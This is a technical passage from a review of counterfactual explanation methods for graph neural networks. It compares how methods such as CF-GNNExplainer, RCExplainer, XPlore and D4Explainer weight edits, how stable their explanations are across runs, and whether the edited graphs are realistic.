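On the four-node graph, the explanation with the smallest penalty depends on how edge deletions are weighted against feature changes. Suppose deleting the edge to $a$ has a penalty of $1-\alpha$ and the feature changes have a penalty of $\alpha$ times their size. The edge deletion then has the smaller penalty only when $\alpha$ is above about 0.44 for absolute changes, 0.68 for the sum of squared changes, or 0.89 for the mean of squared changes over the four nodes. At $\alpha=0.6$, the explanation for the same prediction is therefore "the link between $t$ and $a$" with an absolute penalty, but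 "slightly lower values at all four nodes" with a squared one.

The difference between summing and averaging the L1 loss is very large on real data. A CiteSeer neighbourhood of 20 papers has 74,060 feature entries. If the loss is averaged over these entries, as it is by default in common software, changing one word adds 0.0000135 to it. Deleting an edge raises $\mathcal L_E$ by at least 0.23, about as much as changing 17,000 words would add to the L1 loss. Giorgi and colleagues do not specify whether they average this term, but doing so would help to explain why COMBINEX deletes so few edges on CiteSeer.

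De Sanctis and colleagues add the two distances with equal weight:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{dist}}=\|A-A'\|+\|X-X'\|.$$

This only appears to fix the rate, because the rate still depends on the units of the features. Raising an income by 1,100 pounds adds 1.1 to the distance if the data are in thousands of pounds and 1,100 if they are in pounds. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation makes the distance independent of units, but someone must still decide whether one standard deviation of income should count as much as one connection or five.

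XPlore reports the size of a counterfactual as sparsity and edit distance, both of which count only structural changes. A counterfactual that rescaled every feature but changed no edges would therefore have a size of zero. Reporting edge and feature changes separately, and showing the smallest counterfactual of each kind where both exist, would be more informative. A user could then judge which is the smaller change in practice.

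### Masks for each node or for each column

GNNExplainer trains one mask value per feature and applies it to all nodes, while COMBINEX and XPlore train a separate number for each feature of each node. For 20 CiteSeer papers with 3,703 features each, GNNExplainer trains 3,703 numbers and the other two methods train 74,060.

A shared gate shows whether a word matters anywhere in the neighbourhood, and it is easy to read. It is a coarse way to find counterfactuals, however, because closing it erases the word from every paper at once. The four-node graph has only one feature, so a shared gate multiplies the score and changes the prediction only when it erases the feature from all four nodes. A separate gate on $a$ can change the prediction by closing only about two thirds of the way.

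Using separate mask values for each node allows smaller edits, but the method must then specify which nodes' features can change. For node classification, XPlore perturbs the features of every node in the graph, not just those of the target. This can change the predictions for other nodes too, so De Sanctis and colleagues suggest an optional penalty to help preserve those nodes' classes. On five datasets, XPlore's validity for single nodes was on average 62.3 percentage points higher than CF-GNNExplainer's. One of the five explained models had only 3.4% accuracy, on a task with 1,323 labels.

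### Features that a person could change

An applicant can try to raise their own income but not a friend's, and they can't lower their age. The author of a manuscript can add words to it but not to the published papers it cites. A counterfactual that changes those papers may still show what the model relies on, but the author can't act on it.

In COMBINEX, setting both limits of a column's range to the same value fixes that feature, and setting the lower limit to the current value allows only increases, which would suit years of education. But each column's limits apply to all nodes, so fixing the age column at 40 would also change a 60-year-old friend's age to 40. Separate limits for each node and feature would solve this, and could keep the friends' incomes fixed while letting the applicant's rise.

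XPlore has no ranges for features, and De Sanctis and colleagues list more precise control over feature changes as future work.

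## Why masks change from run to run

A mask method can select different edges when it explains the same prediction twice. The cause may be a new random seed for the search, a small change to the graph, different method settings, or a change to the explained model, such as retraining or a new architecture. These causes should be distinguished because if only the seed changed, the difference comes from the search, whereas a retrained model may actually depend on different edges.

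### Two interchangeable edges

Suppose a target has two neighbours, $u$ and $v$, and the model needs both edges to predict class 1:

$$s=p_u+p_v-1.5.$$

The score is 0.5 with both edges, $u$ and $v$, and −0.5 if one is missing. The two smallest counterfactuals are "delete $u$" and "delete $v$", and there is no reason to prefer either.

This makes the problem non-convex. In a convex problem, the average of two best solutions is also a best solution. Here the average gives both edges a weight of 0.5, and thresholding at 0.5 restores the original graph. A trained GNN adds more non-convexity, and Kosan and colleagues give this as the reason explainers produce different explanations with different seeds.

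CF-GNNExplainer starts every mask number at 1, so its result does not depend on a seed. But the fixed start does not break the tie between $u$ and $v$. With the hard mask, a learning rate of 0.1 and $\beta=0.5$, their numbers receive identical gradients and drop below 0 together after about 115 rounds. The prediction then flips, the indicator switches off the prediction term, and the distance term pulls both numbers back above 0. The two edges continue to disappear and return together, so after 500 rounds the method reports both, although removing one would be enough.

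Random starting values break the tie. If the numbers start at 0.98 for $u$ and 1.02 for $v$, the edge to $u$ disappears first, and the method records it as the explanation. The distance term then restores $u$, the prediction term becomes active again, and both numbers fall. Since the distance term acts only on missing edges, each cycle lowers the number for $v$ until it falls below the threshold too. After that, the candidate graph sometimes lacks $u$, sometimes $v$ and sometimes both. When several counterfactuals are equally small, CF-GNNExplainer keeps the latest, so the recorded edge can keep changing, and the iteration limit determines which of the two becomes the final explanation.

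Thresholding can magnify small differences between runs. Soft masks of (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) on edges $u$ and $v$ are almost the same, but at a threshold of 0.5 the first deletes $u$ and the second deletes $v$, so the two explanations have no edge in common.

A small change to the graph can also create a new counterfactual. In the four-node graph, deleting the edge to $b$ leaves a score of 0.075, not quite low enough to flip the prediction. If the feature of $t$ changes from −1 to −1.3, the model still predicts class 1, with a score of 0.382. Deleting the edge to $b$ now gives −0.025, which flips the prediction, so this deletion joins deleting the edge to $a$ as a smallest counterfactual.

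### The GNNX-Bench tests

GNNX-Bench (Kosan et al., ICLR 2024) was the first benchmark of counterfactual explainers for GNNs. It covers seven factual and four counterfactual methods on 13 datasets. It is now partly dated because it predates COMBINEX, XPlore and ATEX-CF, but its stability tests are still among the broadest available.

The measure is the Jaccard similarity between two sets of edges $E$ and $E'$:

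$$J=\frac{|E\cap E'|}{|E\cup E'|}.$$

The Jaccard similarity of two edge sets is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they share no edges. Two ten-edge explanations that share five edges have a similarity of 5/15, or 0.33, even though half the edges in each are shared.

Kosan and colleagues tested the effect of seeds by running each factual method three times on the same GCN and keeping the ten highest-scoring edges from each run. The table shows the average of the three pairwise comparisons. CF² and RCExplainer, which have both a factual and a counterfactual term, ran here with only the factual term. The "random" column gives a rough estimate of the similarity between two random sets of ten edges in a graph of average size for that dataset.

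| Dataset | Edges per graph | Random | GNNExplainer | CF² | RCExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 16 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| MUTAG | 20 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Mutagenicity | 31 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| NCI1 | 32 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Proteins | 73 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| IMDB-B | 97 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

GNNExplainer and CF², which train a new mask for each graph, become less stable as graphs grow, partly because two explanations share fewer edges by chance in a larger graph. In a graph with 16 edges, any two ten-edge explanations must share at least four. On IMDB-B, two runs of GNNExplainer shared only about three of their ten edges. RCExplainer, which trains one network for all graphs, does not become steadily less stable as graphs grow.

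GNNExplainer's explanations preserved the original prediction about equally often from run to run, even though the edges in them changed. Kosan and colleagues conclude that several explanations of similar quality exist and that no single one can fully account for what the model has learned.

The scores for counterfactual methods are much higher, but for these methods Kosan and colleagues compared the edited graphs rather than the edits. If two runs each delete a different edge from a graph with 31 edges, the edited graphs share 29 of the 31, a similarity of 0.94, even though the explanations have no edge in common. On Mutagenicity, RCExplainer scored between 0.96 and 0.98 with about one deletion per graph. For graphs of average size, two runs that chose the same edge only about 40% of the time would score 0.96. The comparison also includes only graphs for which both runs found a counterfactual,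 which were at most about 4% of the test graphs on Proteins. The stability tests did not include CF-GNNExplainer.

Kosan and colleagues tested the effect of topological noise by adding random edges to each graph. The factual explanations differed more from the originals as more edges were added. Methods that train one network across many graphs were consistently more stable than those that optimise an explanation for each graph separately.

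Changes to node features had very different effects on two sets of molecules. On Mutagenicity, the similarity between edited graphs was still 0.93 for RCExplainer and 0.86 for CF² after half the nodes had their features replaced. On MUTAG, RCExplainer found counterfactuals for 60% of the test molecules with the original features, but for none after 10% of the nodes had new features. The MUTAG result comes from a tenth of 188 molecules, or about 19. Replacing an atom's features can also turn it into a different element, which is a chemical change rather than noise.

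Kosan and colleagues also compared explanations of a GCN with explanations of three other architectures, which they consider the hardest kind of stability to achieve. For CF² on Mutagenicity, similarity fell from 0.77 across seeds to 0.47–0.54 across architectures. For GNNExplainer, it fell only from 0.47 to about 0.43 on Mutagenicity and from 0.18 to 0.17 on IMDB-B. Most of GNNExplainer's apparent sensitivity to the architecture therefore comes from the randomness of its own search, so a comparison between models means little without the corresponding figure for repeated runs on one model.

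The architecture can also determine whether an explainer finds a counterfactual at all. On the AIDS molecules, RCExplainer changed 90% of the predictions of a graph attention network, but only 7% of those of a graph isomorphism network, another common type of GNN.

### Newer tests

*A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* avoids the inflated scores by comparing the edits themselves. Its experiments added or removed 4% of each graph's edges and slightly changed the features of 4% of its nodes, which usually meant one edge or one node. For the molecules in BBBP, they only removed edges. These are the similarities between the edits before and after the change:

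| Dataset | CF² | RSGG-CE | DR-CFGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs (synthetic) | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| BA-3Motifs (synthetic) | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| BA-4Motifs (synthetic) | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| BBBP (molecules) | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Twitter (sentences) | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.82 |
| Graph-SST5 (sentences) | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.80 |

CF² deletes about two edges per molecule on BBBP, and two such explanations that share one edge have a similarity of 0.33. Changing a single bond therefore replaced roughly half of a typical explanation, though some of the difference may come from a new random start rather than the changed bond. Differences between RSGG-CE's explanations may also be partly random, because it samples its edits from learned probabilities and can choose different ones even on an unchanged graph.

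A second test measured how many counterfactuals still changed the prediction after such noise. Only GCFExplainer, which looks for counterfactuals that apply to many graphs at once, did well on every dataset. Among the methods that explain individual predictions, those that did well on synthetic graphs did poorly on real ones, and vice versa.

*GRAFT* (2026) examines how retraining a GNN changes the features an explanation selects. Its method identifies the features most important to a model as a whole, so its results apply to counterfactual masks only by analogy. Across GNNs trained from different random starting weights, the selected features had a similarity of 0.90 for a GCN on Cora but 0.11 for a graph attention network on CiteSeer. A baseline that selects the most frequent features scored 1.00 because it ignores the model, so high stability is not evidence that an explanation is correct.

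A few repeated runs also give only a rough estimate of how much results vary. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) reruns its method with three seeds on 20 graphs from each dataset to estimate the noise floor, the variation from changing only the seed. It warns that a standard deviation from three seeds indicates only an order of magnitude. If the results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the measured value to more than six times it.

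### How far the explained model was trained

Another cause is how much the explained model was trained, which affected some of the explainers that Giorgi and colleagues tested. They give no figures for this effect in their discussion of the results, but the loss functions could explain it.

Longer training often makes a classifier more confident. Multiplying the model's only weight by 10 crudely imitates this on the four-node graph. Every score becomes ten times as large but keeps its sign, so every possible edited graph stays in the same predicted class. The probability of class 1 for the original graph rises from 0.612 to 0.990.

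CF-GNNExplainer lowers the log-probability of the original class. The slope of this log-probability with respect to the score is one minus the probability of that class. It falls from 0.388 to 0.010, and the score's tenfold greater sensitivity to each edge only partly makes up for this. At a learning rate of 0.1, the edge to $a$ would disappear after about 840 rounds instead of 223. With a limit of 500 rounds, the search would find no counterfactual, even though deleting $a$ is still the smallest one.

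A loss that raises the log-probability of the target class, as in COMBINEX, avoids this problem. With two classes, its slope is the probability of the original class, which is close to 1 when the model is confident. This difference between losses could explain why training affects some explainers and not others. It may also partly explain why CF-GNNExplainer changed so few predictions on Cora in Giorgi and colleagues' tests.

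### RCExplainer: one network for many graphs

Bajaj, Chu and colleagues included stability in their definition of the problem in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021). They look for a small set of edges that stays the same when random noise affects the graph and whose removal lowers the model's confidence as much as possible. They argue that a mask trained on a single graph easily overfits the noise in that graph. Their method, RCExplainer, instead trains one network on many graphs, using decision rules that the explained model applies to all of them.

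These rules come from the last stage of the GNN. The message-passing layers turn a graph $G$ into a vector $\phi(G)$, and the remaining layers turn that vector into a class. If the remaining layers use ReLU or a similar function, flat boundaries divide the space of vectors into regions, and graphs whose vectors fall in the same region receive the same class. The number of boundaries can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so RCExplainer uses a sample of 50 per class. It finds each boundary from one training graph by extrapolating the gap between the two highest class scores linearly to where it reaches zero.

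A greedy search then builds a region for each class. It repeatedly adds the boundary that excludes the most graphs from other classes and the fewest from the region's own class. After finishing a region, it removes the graphs inside and starts again with the rest.

The explanation network is small, with two layers and 64 hidden units. For every edge, it receives the vectors that the GNN has computed for the two endpoints and returns a number $M_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. Edges above 0.5 form the explanation. During training, $G_\theta$ is the graph with edge weights $M_{ij}$, and $G'_\theta$ is the remainder, with weights $1-M_{ij}$. Let $B_i(G)$ be positive on one side of boundary $i$ and negative on the other, with a size proportional to the distance from it. For the $n$ boundaries around the original graph's region, the two main terms are

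$$\mathcal L_{\text{same}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma\big(-B_i(G)\,B_i(G_\theta)\big),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{opp}}=\min_i\,\sigma\big(B_i(G)\,B_i(G'_\theta)\big).$$

The full loss, summed over all training graphs, is

$$\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{same}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{\text{opp}}+\beta\,\mathcal R_{\text{sparse}}+\mu\,\mathcal R_{\text{discrete}}.$$

The last two terms are the size and entropy penalties used in GNNExplainer. The first term averages over the boundaries because the explanation has to stay on the original side of all of them. The second takes the minimum because the remainder leaves the region once it crosses any one of them. If the original graph has $B=2$ for some boundary, a remainder at $B=1$ gives $\sigma(2)\approx0.88$, and one on the other side at $B=-1$ gives $\sigma(-2)\approx0.12$.

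Once trained, the network explains a new graph in a single pass, with no random start and no search that could end in a different local minimum. A small change to the graph usually changes the node vectors, and hence the mask, only slightly. On Mutagenicity, an explanation took 0.01 seconds, excluding training, compared with 4.6 seconds for CF-GNNExplainer. The network can still differ between training runs, and Kosan and colleagues measured this variation using three seeds. The network also doesn't check that deleting the selected edges changes the prediction, so a user has to test this separately.

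To measure robustness, Bajaj and colleagues changed up to 30% of the nodes and edges of graphs from Mutagenicity, NCI1 and the synthetic BA-2motifs, keeping only changes that left the prediction the same. They treated the eight highest-ranked edges of the original explanation as correct and measured how well the mask for the changed graph ranked them above the other edges. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance level.

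Averaged over ten runs, RCExplainer had the highest AUC on all three datasets, although PGExplainer, which also shares one network across graphs, came close on Mutagenicity. CF-GNNExplainer was less robust than RCExplainer, and GNNExplainer did worst on most datasets. Even without noise, GNNExplainer's AUC was well below 1 because its results differed from run to run. A version of RCExplainer without the boundaries, trained directly on the class probabilities, did clearly worse on BA-2motifs and NCI1, so the shared boundaries add robustness beyond what the shared network provides.

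The value of $\lambda$ still matters. Bajaj and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 0.9 on BA-2motifs and measured fidelity, which they define as the drop in the original class's probability after deleting the explanation. Fidelity was best at 0.1 and worst at 0.9, where the counterfactual term has little weight.

A mask scores well on AUC if it stays the same under noise, even if the original explanation was wrong. The noise in these tests preserves the predicted class, but it can change which edges the prediction depends on, as the new feature of $t$ did in the four-node graph. If a method's masks never changed in such cases, they would be stable but wrong. Sharing a network across graphs carries some of this risk, because an unusual graph may receive an explanation that suits similar but more typical graphs.

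### Error or information

Different counterfactuals can be equally true. In the model that needs both $u$ and $v$, deleting either edge changes the prediction, and a user may be able to act on only one of them. A similarity of 0 between two runs can therefore result as much from the model as from a flaw in the method.

A case study in the appendix of *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* shows this useful kind of disagreement. Its synthetic graphs belong to three classes. Every graph contains two patterns, and any two classes share exactly one pattern. For a graph of class 1, RCExplainer marked one pattern when it used only the boundary with class 2, and the other when it used only the boundary with class 3. Both explanations are correct, because each pattern separates class 1 from a different class. An untargeted search that returned one pattern in one run and the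 other in the next would look unstable unless each explanation was reported with the class the prediction changed to.

The reply applies only to explanations that pass the relevant checks. If one run returns $\{u,v\}$ and another returns $\{u\}$, the larger set contains an unnecessary edge, and pruning would remove it. If one run returns nothing and another finds a counterfactual, the first search has failed. The model with the tenfold weight makes the same decisions as the original model on every edited graph, so a different explanation can only be a search error.

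Disagreement between different models is harder to judge. Two networks with the same accuracy may rely on different edges, and their explanations should then differ. One way to check is to delete the edges in the first model's explanation and run the second model on the resulting graph. If its prediction also changes, the edges are a counterfactual for both models, and the two searches may just have picked different alternatives. If the prediction stays the same, the models respond differently to those deletions.

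Even when several explanations are valid, showing the user only one can mislead them. A rejected applicant who reads that one connection was decisive cannot know that another run would have selected a different one. Having valid alternatives is therefore a reason to show several explanations rather than pick one at random.

### Repeated runs and sets of explanations

Averaging the masks from several runs does not solve the problem. If half the runs delete edge $u$ and the other half delete edge $v$, both edges have an average weight of 0.5, and thresholding can restore the original graph. No edge is deleted in every run, and deleting both removes more than is needed to change the prediction. It is better to keep each run's result whole, test it on the model being explained, prune it and remove duplicates.

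The number of runs needed depends on how often the search finds each counterfactual. With two equally likely counterfactuals, five runs have about a 6% chance of missing one. If a counterfactual turns up in only 5% of runs, it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. CF-GNNExplainer uses a fixed start, so repeating it adds nothing unless the user varies the starting values. In a small neighbourhood, an exhaustive search is more reliable because it can list all the smallest counterfactuals and gives the same answer each time.

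DR-CFGNN returns a set of counterfactuals and ranks them by the drop in the original class's probability, multiplied by a factor that decreases with the number of edits. With its published settings, the factor is 1 for one edit, 0.77 for three and 0.29 for five. On the four-node graph with the changed feature, deleting $a$ lowers the probability of class 1 by 0.20 and deleting $b$ lowers it by 0.10, so $a$ ranks first. Deleting $a$ is also more robust, because it would still change the prediction if the feature of $t$ moved from −1.3 to −1.2, whereas deleting $b$ would not.

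A set of counterfactuals can also show a pattern that no single counterfactual reveals. For example, when a prediction depends on all nine bonds of nitrobenzene, a method that reports only one bond may report a different one when the seed changes. A set containing all nine shows that deleting any one of them changes the prediction, which is true for every seed.

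## Why a valid mask can be unrealistic

A set of edits can change the prediction on every run and still produce a graph that could not exist in reality. For example, cutting a carbon–carbon bond in nitrobenzene leaves two atoms one bond short, so the edited graph does not describe a stable molecule unless hydrogen atoms fill the gaps. The counterfactual still counts as valid because validity requires only a different prediction.

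The edited graph may break a rule of its domain, as when a carbon atom has five bonds, a molecule falls into two pieces or an old paper cites a newer one. It may obey every rule but differ so much from the model's training data (an out-of-distribution input) that the prediction is unreliable. Or it may be an ordinary graph that nobody could bring about. For Alice, the loan applicant who needs a fourth connection, Zhang and colleagues note that a link to a billionaire would be enough but is implausible, whereas a link to a peer is feasible.

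Each failure can occur without the others. A 2001 paper cannot cite a 2015 paper, but adding that edge gives both papers ordinary numbers of links, so the graph looks typical if the GNN's input has no dates. A chemist may be able to make a molecule unlike any in the training data. Whether someone can act on an edit also depends on the person and the moment. An author can add a reference before publication but not afterwards, although the adjacency matrix is the same in both cases.

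### Molecules in pieces

Kosan and colleagues tested one domain rule in GNNX-Bench. Molecules rarely consist of unconnected parts, so they counted how many counterfactuals were connected graphs and compared this with the number they would expect from the test set:

| Dataset | Method | Expected connected | Observed connected | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | RCExplainer | 233.05 | 70 | < 0.00001 |
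| Mutagenicity | CF² | 206.65 | 0 | < 0.00001 |
| AIDS | RCExplainer | 17.6 | 8 | < 0.00001 |
| AIDS | CF² | 1.76 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| MUTAG | RCExplainer | 11 | 9 | 0.55 |
| MUTAG | CF² | 4 | 1 | 0.13 |

The evidence is strongest on Mutagenicity, where both methods found many counterfactuals. The result for CF² on AIDS means little despite the small p-value, because it involves so few graphs.

Much of the table can be explained by how many edges a graph can lose and stay connected. A connected graph with $n$ nodes needs at least $n-1$ edges, so one with $m$ edges can lose at most $m-n+1$. The average molecule in Mutagenicity has 30.3 atoms and 30.8 bonds, which gives a limit of about 1.5. CF² deleted 2.8 bonds on average, so it would disconnect a typical molecule whichever bonds it chose. RCExplainer deleted about one, which keeps the molecule connected only if the bond belongs to a ring. The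 molecules in MUTAG have more rings, which raises the limit to 2.9, and most of RCExplainer's counterfactuals there stayed connected. The failure therefore comes largely from deletion itself, and training the mask better would not remove it.

The same method can score very differently under a different rule. In *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable*, Bechtoldt and Bender (2026) checked counterfactuals with RDKit, a chemistry program that tests whether each atom has a possible number of bonds. On Mutagenicity, RDKit accepted nearly all of the CF² counterfactuals that also changed a second model's prediction. Deletion cannot give an atom too many bonds, and the check evidently accepts separate fragments. On Benzene, where the task is to detect a benzene ring, none passed, probably because cutting a ring leaves bonds marked as aromatic outside any ring.

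Adding edges creates the opposite risk, that an atom will have too many bonds. De Sanctis and colleagues respect valence in the molecule they use to illustrate XPlore, but they caution in the caption that the method has no chemical knowledge and may violate valence in practice. The adjacency matrix also doesn't specify whether a new bond is single or double, so Bechtoldt and Bender had to treat every added bond as single, the choice least likely to exceed an atom's limit.

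### Flips without evidence for the new class

A classifier must assign a class to every graph, even one that contains no evidence for any class. Suppose the pattern for class 1 is a ring and the pattern for class 2 is a house. The scores are $z_1=e_1$ and $z_2=e_2+0.3$, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ measure how much of each pattern is present. A graph with a ring has $e_1=2$ and $e_2=0$, so class 1 has a probability of 0.85. Breaking up the ring reduces $e_1$ to 0, and the model predicts class 2 with a probability of 0.57, although the graph contains no house. This prediction depends only on the constant 0.3. If the constant were −0.3, the model would still predict class 1 after the ring was broken up.

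In *D4Explainer*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) base their criticism of deletion masks on this effect. In their example, CF-GNNExplainer removes edges from a tree, and the model can then predict "cycle" with high probability even though the remaining graph has no feature of a cycle. They attribute the changed prediction to the graph lying outside the training distribution, and argue that methods restricted to existing edges rely heavily on such changes.

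Their evidence is a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional projection of the graphs in which the counterfactual lies away from the real cycles. Distances in such plots are unreliable, but the argument does not depend on them, since no deletion can turn a tree into a cycle. In the earlier comparison, CF-GNNExplainer and CF² apparently deleted every edge of every tree, which is an extreme case of the same problem.

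The criticism is less convincing for classes that have no pattern of their own. If "harmless" means only that a molecule has no toxic group, deleting that group is enough to put the molecule in the new class. Deletion can then give a sound explanation for a change from "mutagenic" to "harmless", but not for the reverse. The counterfactual may still be out of distribution for another reason, such as the deletion splitting the molecule.

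### Comparing graphs by their embeddings

De Sanctis and colleagues tried to measure realism with graph embeddings. They used ten existing embedding methods, including Graph2Vec and NetLSD, and computed the cosine similarity between each original and its counterfactual. For $M$ embedding methods and $N$ graphs, the score is

$$CS=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e_{ji}\cdot e'_{ji}}{|e_{ji}|\,|e'_{ji}|},$$

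where $e_{ji}$ is the embedding of the original graph $i$ under method $j$, and $e'_{ji}$ is that of its counterfactual. XPlore often made many edits, but its similarity was higher than that of competing methods that made about as many. De Sanctis and colleagues conclude that it relies less on out-of-distribution effects.

However, the score compares a counterfactual with its original, not with the training data, so a tiny edit that exploits a weakness of the model would score close to 1. Cosine similarity also ignores vector length, so embeddings of $(1,1)$ and $(10,10)$ count as identical. At least one of the ten methods, LDP, was designed for graphs without node attributes, so it is a poor test of XPlore's feature changes.

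A second test, almost the opposite of the first, checks whether the counterfactual's embedding has moved to the region of the new class. In De Sanctis and colleagues' t-SNE plot, XPlore's counterfactual for a tree lies among the graphs with cycles, while those of CF-GNNExplainer and RSGG-CE remain among the trees. When XPlore starts from a graph with a cycle, it sometimes fails to reach the trees, and the appendix describes one such case as a significant error.

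De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that the out-of-distribution effect persists. They attribute it to the explained model, which has limited expressive power and was not trained against adversarial inputs, and they hope a more robust model would reduce the problem. They may be right, but a different model doesn't help a user who needs an explanation of the one already in use.

### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

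If removing a tree's edges made the model classify it as "cycle", the result would also be an adversarial example. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, and ask why only the former seem to explain anything. They attribute the difference to what the changes mean to a person. Explaining a deep network satisfactorily would then require a way to interpret its hidden representations.

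*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent, and derives upper bounds on the distance between their solutions. Freiesleben's *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) also starts from the optimisation goal the two share. Zhang and colleagues, who summarise Freiesleben's paper, note that it deals with models whose input features are independent. In a graph, editing one edge affects the messages that reach many nodes.

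Intent is one way to separate attacks from explanations. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks as attempts to reduce a model's performance and explanations as attempts to make the model understandable. Intent can shape the search, because an attacker has no reason to make fewer edits than the budget allows. On Cora, the attack methods Nettack and GOttack used all five permitted edits, while ATEX-CF used 1.6 on average. But if an analyst and a spammer delete the same edge from the same graph, the model's response is the same despite their different intents, and it provides the same evidence about how the model works.

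Another option is to count realistic graphs as explanations and unrealistic ones as adversarial examples. By this standard, the edgeless tree is adversarial even though nobody meant to attack the model. But realistic graphs can also fool a model. Bechtoldt and Bender point out that classifiers have erratic local variations even among realistic graphs, so a search for the smallest realistic change may find one of these variations instead of a pattern the model uses more generally.

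When the true label is known, it gives a clearer way to tell a counterfactual from an attack. Zhang and colleagues define an attack by the model's error on the true class, whereas a counterfactual only has to change the model's original prediction. Adding an edge that creates a cycle in a tree and changes the prediction to "cycle" is a counterfactual but not an attack, because the new prediction is correct. For most edited molecules, however, nobody knows the true label without a laboratory test.

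Bechtoldt and Bender count a flip as non-adversarial if the edited graph also changes the prediction of a second, separately trained model. On Mutagenicity, 64% of XPlore's flips passed this test, compared with 82% of CF²'s. The test filters out flips that depend on the quirks of a single model, but two models trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

### Hard rules and soft penalties

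The most direct remedy is to forbid impossible edits. Bechtoldt and Bender mention two methods that do this for molecules. MEG uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to edit a molecule using only operations that respect valence. MMACE produces chemically valid neighbours of a molecule by changing its description in SELFIES, a text notation for molecules.

A mask can enforce some rules if it is learned on a supergraph that leaves out the forbidden edges. But a list of permitted edges cannot express a rule about combinations. A carbon atom with three single bonds can form only one more, so either of two candidate bonds may be acceptable, but not both. A ring stays connected after losing any one bond but not after losing two. A method has to check such rules on the whole edited graph. Someone also has to write the rules down, and even a graph that obeys them all may be far from the training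 data.

ATEX-CF uses soft penalties that require less knowledge of the domain. Let $d_i$ be the degree of node $i$ and $c_i$ its clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of its neighbours that are themselves linked. With $\tilde d_i$ and $\tilde c_i$ for the values after editing, Zhang and colleagues add the penalty

$$\mathcal L_{\text{plau}}=\alpha_{\text{deg}}\sum_i\frac{|\tilde d_i-d_i|}{1+d_i}+\alpha_{\text{motif}}\sum_i|\tilde c_i-c_i|$$

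to the loss, with default weights of 1.5 and 1. Computing it is cheap, because the sums cover only the nodes around the target.

The first term penalises large relative changes in degree, so it penalises links to well-connected nodes less. If Alice links to a peer who also has three connections, the sum is $1/4+1/4=0.5$. If she links to a billionaire with 99 connections, it is $1/4+1/100=0.26$. The degree penalty is therefore lower for the implausible link in Zhang and colleagues' own example. The clustering penalty tends to be lower too, since one more neighbour usually changes a hub's coefficient very little.

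Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty by removing parts of the loss on Cora:

| Loss | Changed predictions | Edits | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.71 | 1.62 | 0.75 |
| Without the plausibility penalty | 0.68 | 1.57 | 0.71 |
| Without the penalty on size | 0.70 | 1.66 | 0.71 |
| Without either | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.68 |

The gain in plausibility from 0.71 to 0.75 is small, and the comparison is partly circular because the score is computed from a penalty in the search's own loss. With the default scaling, the score simplifies to $2/(1+e^{\mathcal L_{\text{plau}}})$, which is 1 for an unedited graph and falls as the penalty rises. The ablation therefore shows that the search can lower this penalty, but not that people would find the results more realistic.

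The score also depends on how many edits a method makes, since each edit adds to the sums. This helps explain why Nettack and GOttack, with five edits each, scored 0.13 and 0.10 on Cora, while CF-GNNExplainer scored 0.64 with 1.7 edits. In the experiment with unequal costs, forbidding additions lowered plausibility from 0.71 to 0.62, even though a ban on new citations between published papers rules out impossible edits.

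Zhang and colleagues point to their pruning step as a way to handle rules such as the order of publication, but pruning does not remove an impossible citation if the flip in the prediction depends on it.

### Generative models in place of the mask

Kosan and colleagues suggest adding a loss term that measures how likely a graph is under a generative model, which learns from a dataset to produce similar graphs. Other methods use such a model to generate the counterfactual directly. Both approaches require training a second model on a dataset large and varied enough to show what realistic graphs look like.

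CLEAR uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a graph into a short vector and decodes it into a new graph. The decoder outputs edge probabilities and node features but not bond types. In GNNX-Bench, CLEAR ran out of memory on Mutagenicity, Proteins and a larger set of molecules. On MUTAG it changed 45% of predictions, with an average of 17 edits. On AIDS it changed 16%, with about 165 edits to molecules that average 16 bonds. A counterfactual with ten times as many edits as the original graph's bonds is effectively a different graph, so it helps little in explaining the original prediction.

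#### D4Explainer

D4Explainer uses diffusion, in which a network learns to remove random noise. The method switches entries of the adjacency matrix on and off at random over $T$ steps, until nothing of the graph $G_0$ remains. A denoising network receives the noisy graph $G_t$, the original node features and the noise level, and predicts a probability for every possible edge. Sampling from these probabilities gives a candidate $\tilde G_0$. For one graph of class $y$, with averages over the random noise left out, the two losses are

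$$\mathcal L_{\text{dist}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-2\bar\beta_t+\frac1T\Big)\log p_\theta(G_0\mid G_t),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{cf}}=-\log\big(1-P(y\mid\tilde G_0)\big),$$

and training minimises $\mathcal L_{\text{dist}}+\alpha\mathcal L_{\text{cf}}$. The number $\bar\beta_t$ is the probability that an entry differs from its original value after $t$ steps. It approaches 1/2 as the noise takes over, so the weight in the first loss falls from about 1 to $1/T$. Chen and colleagues describe the weighting as favouring the harder, noisier steps, but the printed formula does the reverse.

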